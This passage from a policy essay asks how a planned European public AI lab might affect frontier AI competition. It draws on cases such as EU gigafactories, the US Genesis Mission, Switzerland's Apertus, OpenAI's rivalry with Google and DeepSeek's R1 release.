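Europe plans larger public facilities. *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* describes gigafactories with around 100,000 chips each, four times as many as the "AI factories" already under construction. One gigafactory would have almost nine times EFAI's computing power, though its chips would still be American. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the EU had opened a €30 billion call for up to seven gigafactories, but that only about €1 billion was committed.

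At its planned size, EFAI will not take many chips away from the companies. It could have a larger effect on hiring, because using public computers leaves more of its private money for salaries. For example, €100 million a year would pay 200 people €500,000 each. American labs have offered their most sought-after researchers much more than that, but losing 200 people would seriously hurt a company the size of Mistral.

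### Contests, partnerships and a public model

The European Commission has also tried to support AI developers through competitions. In 2024, four small companies won its Large AI Grand Challenge and shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours. Each had to train a language model within a year and either release it for non-commercial use or publish its findings. One winner, the Latvian company Tilde, released an open model for European languages in 2025. The Commission's later Frontier AI Grand Challenge used the same approach to support a single consortium in building a larger model.

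Unlike ordinary prizes, these contests give winners computing time before they have built anything, so a winner has little reason to rush. But the first contest's 8 million hours would last EFAI only a month, and there is no public sign that either competition has changed a frontier lab's prices or plans.

The US government's Genesis Mission is a partnership with the frontier AI labs. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order required the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use AI to speed up research in fields such as energy, materials and biology. In December, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

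Despite the comparison, nobody merged the companies or told them to stop competing. The government supplies facilities and data and is also a customer. Access is more restricted than at an open lab because the order calls for security checks and lets partners protect their trade secrets. Google gave the national laboratories early access to some of its scientific AI tools, so the mission has affected whom a company serves. No company has publicly said that the mission led it to work faster or slower, or to change its safety tests.

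The mission has so many partners that it resembles the arrangement in Gan's model where giving every finisher a contract calms the race. However, the agreements are worth little compared with what the labs hope to earn elsewhere, so any calming effect is probably tiny. The new computers could have a larger effect by speeding up the race. Nvidia and the software company Oracle agreed to build Solstice with the department's Argonne National Laboratory, and public orders of that size encourage chipmakers to expand.

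Switzerland's project has been the most open. In September 2025, the country's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model in two sizes, the larger with 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions and the means to reconstruct the training data. Companies that release open-weight models usually keep their training data secret.

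The Swiss team trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the larger version took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about a third of the estimate for GPT-4, which was by then two and a half years old. The lack of any visible reaction is unsurprising, because Apertus could not take customers from the frontier labs and companies had already released stronger open-weight models.

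The team was also unusually careful about consent. If a website's owner had asked AI developers not to collect its text, the team left that text out, even if someone had collected it before the request. Apertus had less training data as a result. The Swiss scientists could accept that because, like the structural genomics groups in Hill and Stein's study, they weren't trying to beat anyone. It is hard to know whether they would have kept the rule if a rival had been about to release the same model.

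### OpenAI as an open competitor to Google

OpenAI was a private organisation from the start, but in 2015 it had much in common with the open lab that some people now want governments to build. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other founders announced it that December as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. They wrote that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", strongly encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, then led the field.

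Musk later sued OpenAI, and the dispute made many of the founders' emails public. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The founders thus meant to win the race themselves, which they hoped would make it safer.

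The first effect was on pay. On the day of the public announcement, Altman wrote that DeepMind was preparing very large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and proposed raising everyone's salary by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016, Musk told his colleagues to go even higher, because without the best people they would lose to DeepMind. Goolsbee's work would predict this competition for scarce researchers, which started before OpenAI had produced anything.

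OpenAI's commitment to openness was weaker than it looked. In January 2016, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup." Sutskever argued that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He still thought publishing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

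OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far below the $1 billion pledged. In December 2018, Musk, who had left the board, warned that competing with Google would take billions of dollars a year. To raise more money, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019 that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

OpenAI published less as it grew. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in a detailed paper but sold access to the model instead of releasing it. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and hardware, citing both competition and safety. The two reasons are hard to separate, since a company that wants to protect its lead can also worry about misuse.

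OpenAI's effect on Google is clearer. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the general public, partly out of concern for its reputation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two main AI research groups that April. Google also told its researchers to hold back papers until it had turned the work into products, according to the Washington Post. ChatGPT was based on the transformer, a design that Google's scientists had published in 2017, so Google had good reason to think its openness had helped a competitor.

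The number of competitors grew too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. OpenAI, which its founders had meant as a counterweight to one company, therefore helped to create a race among several. OpenAI had promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. It has never done so, and the promise is unlikely to restrain it because OpenAI itself judges when the conditions are met.

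ChatGPT very probably made Google release its chatbot sooner and publish less. It is less clear that an open non-profit caused this, because by 2022 OpenAI had a profit-making arm and a corporate backer. Another company might also have released a similar chatbot within a year or two, since the transformer was public and several labs were training large language models. The case is better evidence of what happens when an open entrant runs short of money. A government could prevent such a shortage by guaranteeing a budget, but at the frontier that budget would have to grow very quickly, and EFAI's backers have so far committed much less.

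### DeepSeek's open release

DeepSeek belongs to the founder of a Chinese hedge fund and has no declared public mission like OpenAI's. But in January 2025 it did what an open public lab might do and gave away R1, a model close to the best that companies were selling. R1 works through a problem step by step before it answers. On mathematics and programming tests, it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, released in full only a month earlier. DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of its training, but not the training data, and charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price for online use.

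On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because many investors thought cheap models would reduce demand for chips. The same day, Altman called R1 impressive, welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model that people could try for free.

OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and planned to release it around the end of January, so the release date doesn't show that R1 brought it forward. R1 may have influenced the decision to offer the model free. There is better evidence that R1 made OpenAI more open about its models' reasoning. OpenAI had shown users only a short summary of that reasoning, whereas R1 displayed all of it. Altman said that OpenAI would show more and credited R1, and within a week the company had changed the display.

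Altman also wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, but that changing this wasn't the company's highest priority. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, its first open language models since GPT-2. They were weaker than the best models it sold. R1 was probably one reason for the release, along with Meta's open models and customers who wanted to run AI on their own computers.

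DeepSeek had a larger effect on its Chinese rivals. When it cut its prices in May 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and others soon cut theirs. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were better, but in February 2025 Baidu announced that it would make its chatbot free and release its next model openly. Li said the company had learned from DeepSeek that openness could help a model spread. Baidu published the model's weights that June.

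None of this reduced spending at the frontier. In the weeks around the crash, Google, Amazon and Meta all confirmed or announced plans to invest more in 2025 than in 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that when training becomes cheaper, companies spend the savings on smarter models because those are so valuable. He also saw R1 as a reason for stricter American export controls on chips to China. The companies evidently still expected large rewards, as Incyte did when it kept selling its gene database alongside Merck's free one.

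The effect on safety is uncertain. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers days to check its newest models, down from months, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. The report did not single out DeepSeek. That month OpenAI also revised its safety rules to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A careless open release could therefore give a competitor formal grounds to lower its own standards. A public lab would avoid this by testing its models thoroughly before release.

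DeepSeek's example suggests that an open model near the frontier can lower prices and lead some companies to share more, while the leaders keep racing to build the next model. DeepSeek also raised fears of China in the United States, and a European public lab would be less likely to provoke similar fears.

### What to watch when the European lab opens

Any effect on companies could take years to appear, but EFAI's computing power will be an early sign of its plans. If EFAI gets most of a gigafactory, it could train a model that customers might choose over a commercial one. If it keeps its current arrangement, time on shared supercomputers equivalent to 11,400 chips, its papers will matter more to companies than competition from its products.

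Publishing rules deserve as much attention as the promise to be open. Outsiders could see when a public genome laboratory missed its 24-hour publishing deadline, whereas OpenAI's founders set no deadline and could change their minds. EFAI could set a maximum delay, publish its reasons for withholding dangerous results, and deny its investors and start-ups early access. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that EFAI has an advisory committee whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS. Such a committee can object to secrecy but usually can't prevent it.

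Mistral is likely to be affected before the American labs are. It could lose researchers to EFAI, gain free knowledge from it, or both. Hürriyet Daily News reports that at the Paris conference Mistral also promised to build computing capacity with ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Mistral therefore already has close ties with some of the same governments. It would be a sign of crowding out if Mistral dropped a line of research that EFAI had taken up, and of crowding in if it hired more people to work on EFAI's discoveries.

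Price cuts alone will be weak evidence, because AI companies cut prices all the time. A better test would compare the prices of products that use EFAI's published methods with those of similar products that do not, before and after each publication. Researchers should also record companies' announced release dates before EFAI publishes anything, because a company may seem to rush a release in response to a rival when it is only keeping to its schedule, as with o3-mini.

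The most useful sign that EFAI takes safety seriously would be a delayed release, since any lab can promise to be careful. EFAI's governments could let an outside body decide whether its models are ready for release, and accept a missed deadline when that body decides they aren't. If ministers instead announce a date for a European model before anyone has tested it, the lab will be under the kind of pressure that led R101 to set off for India.
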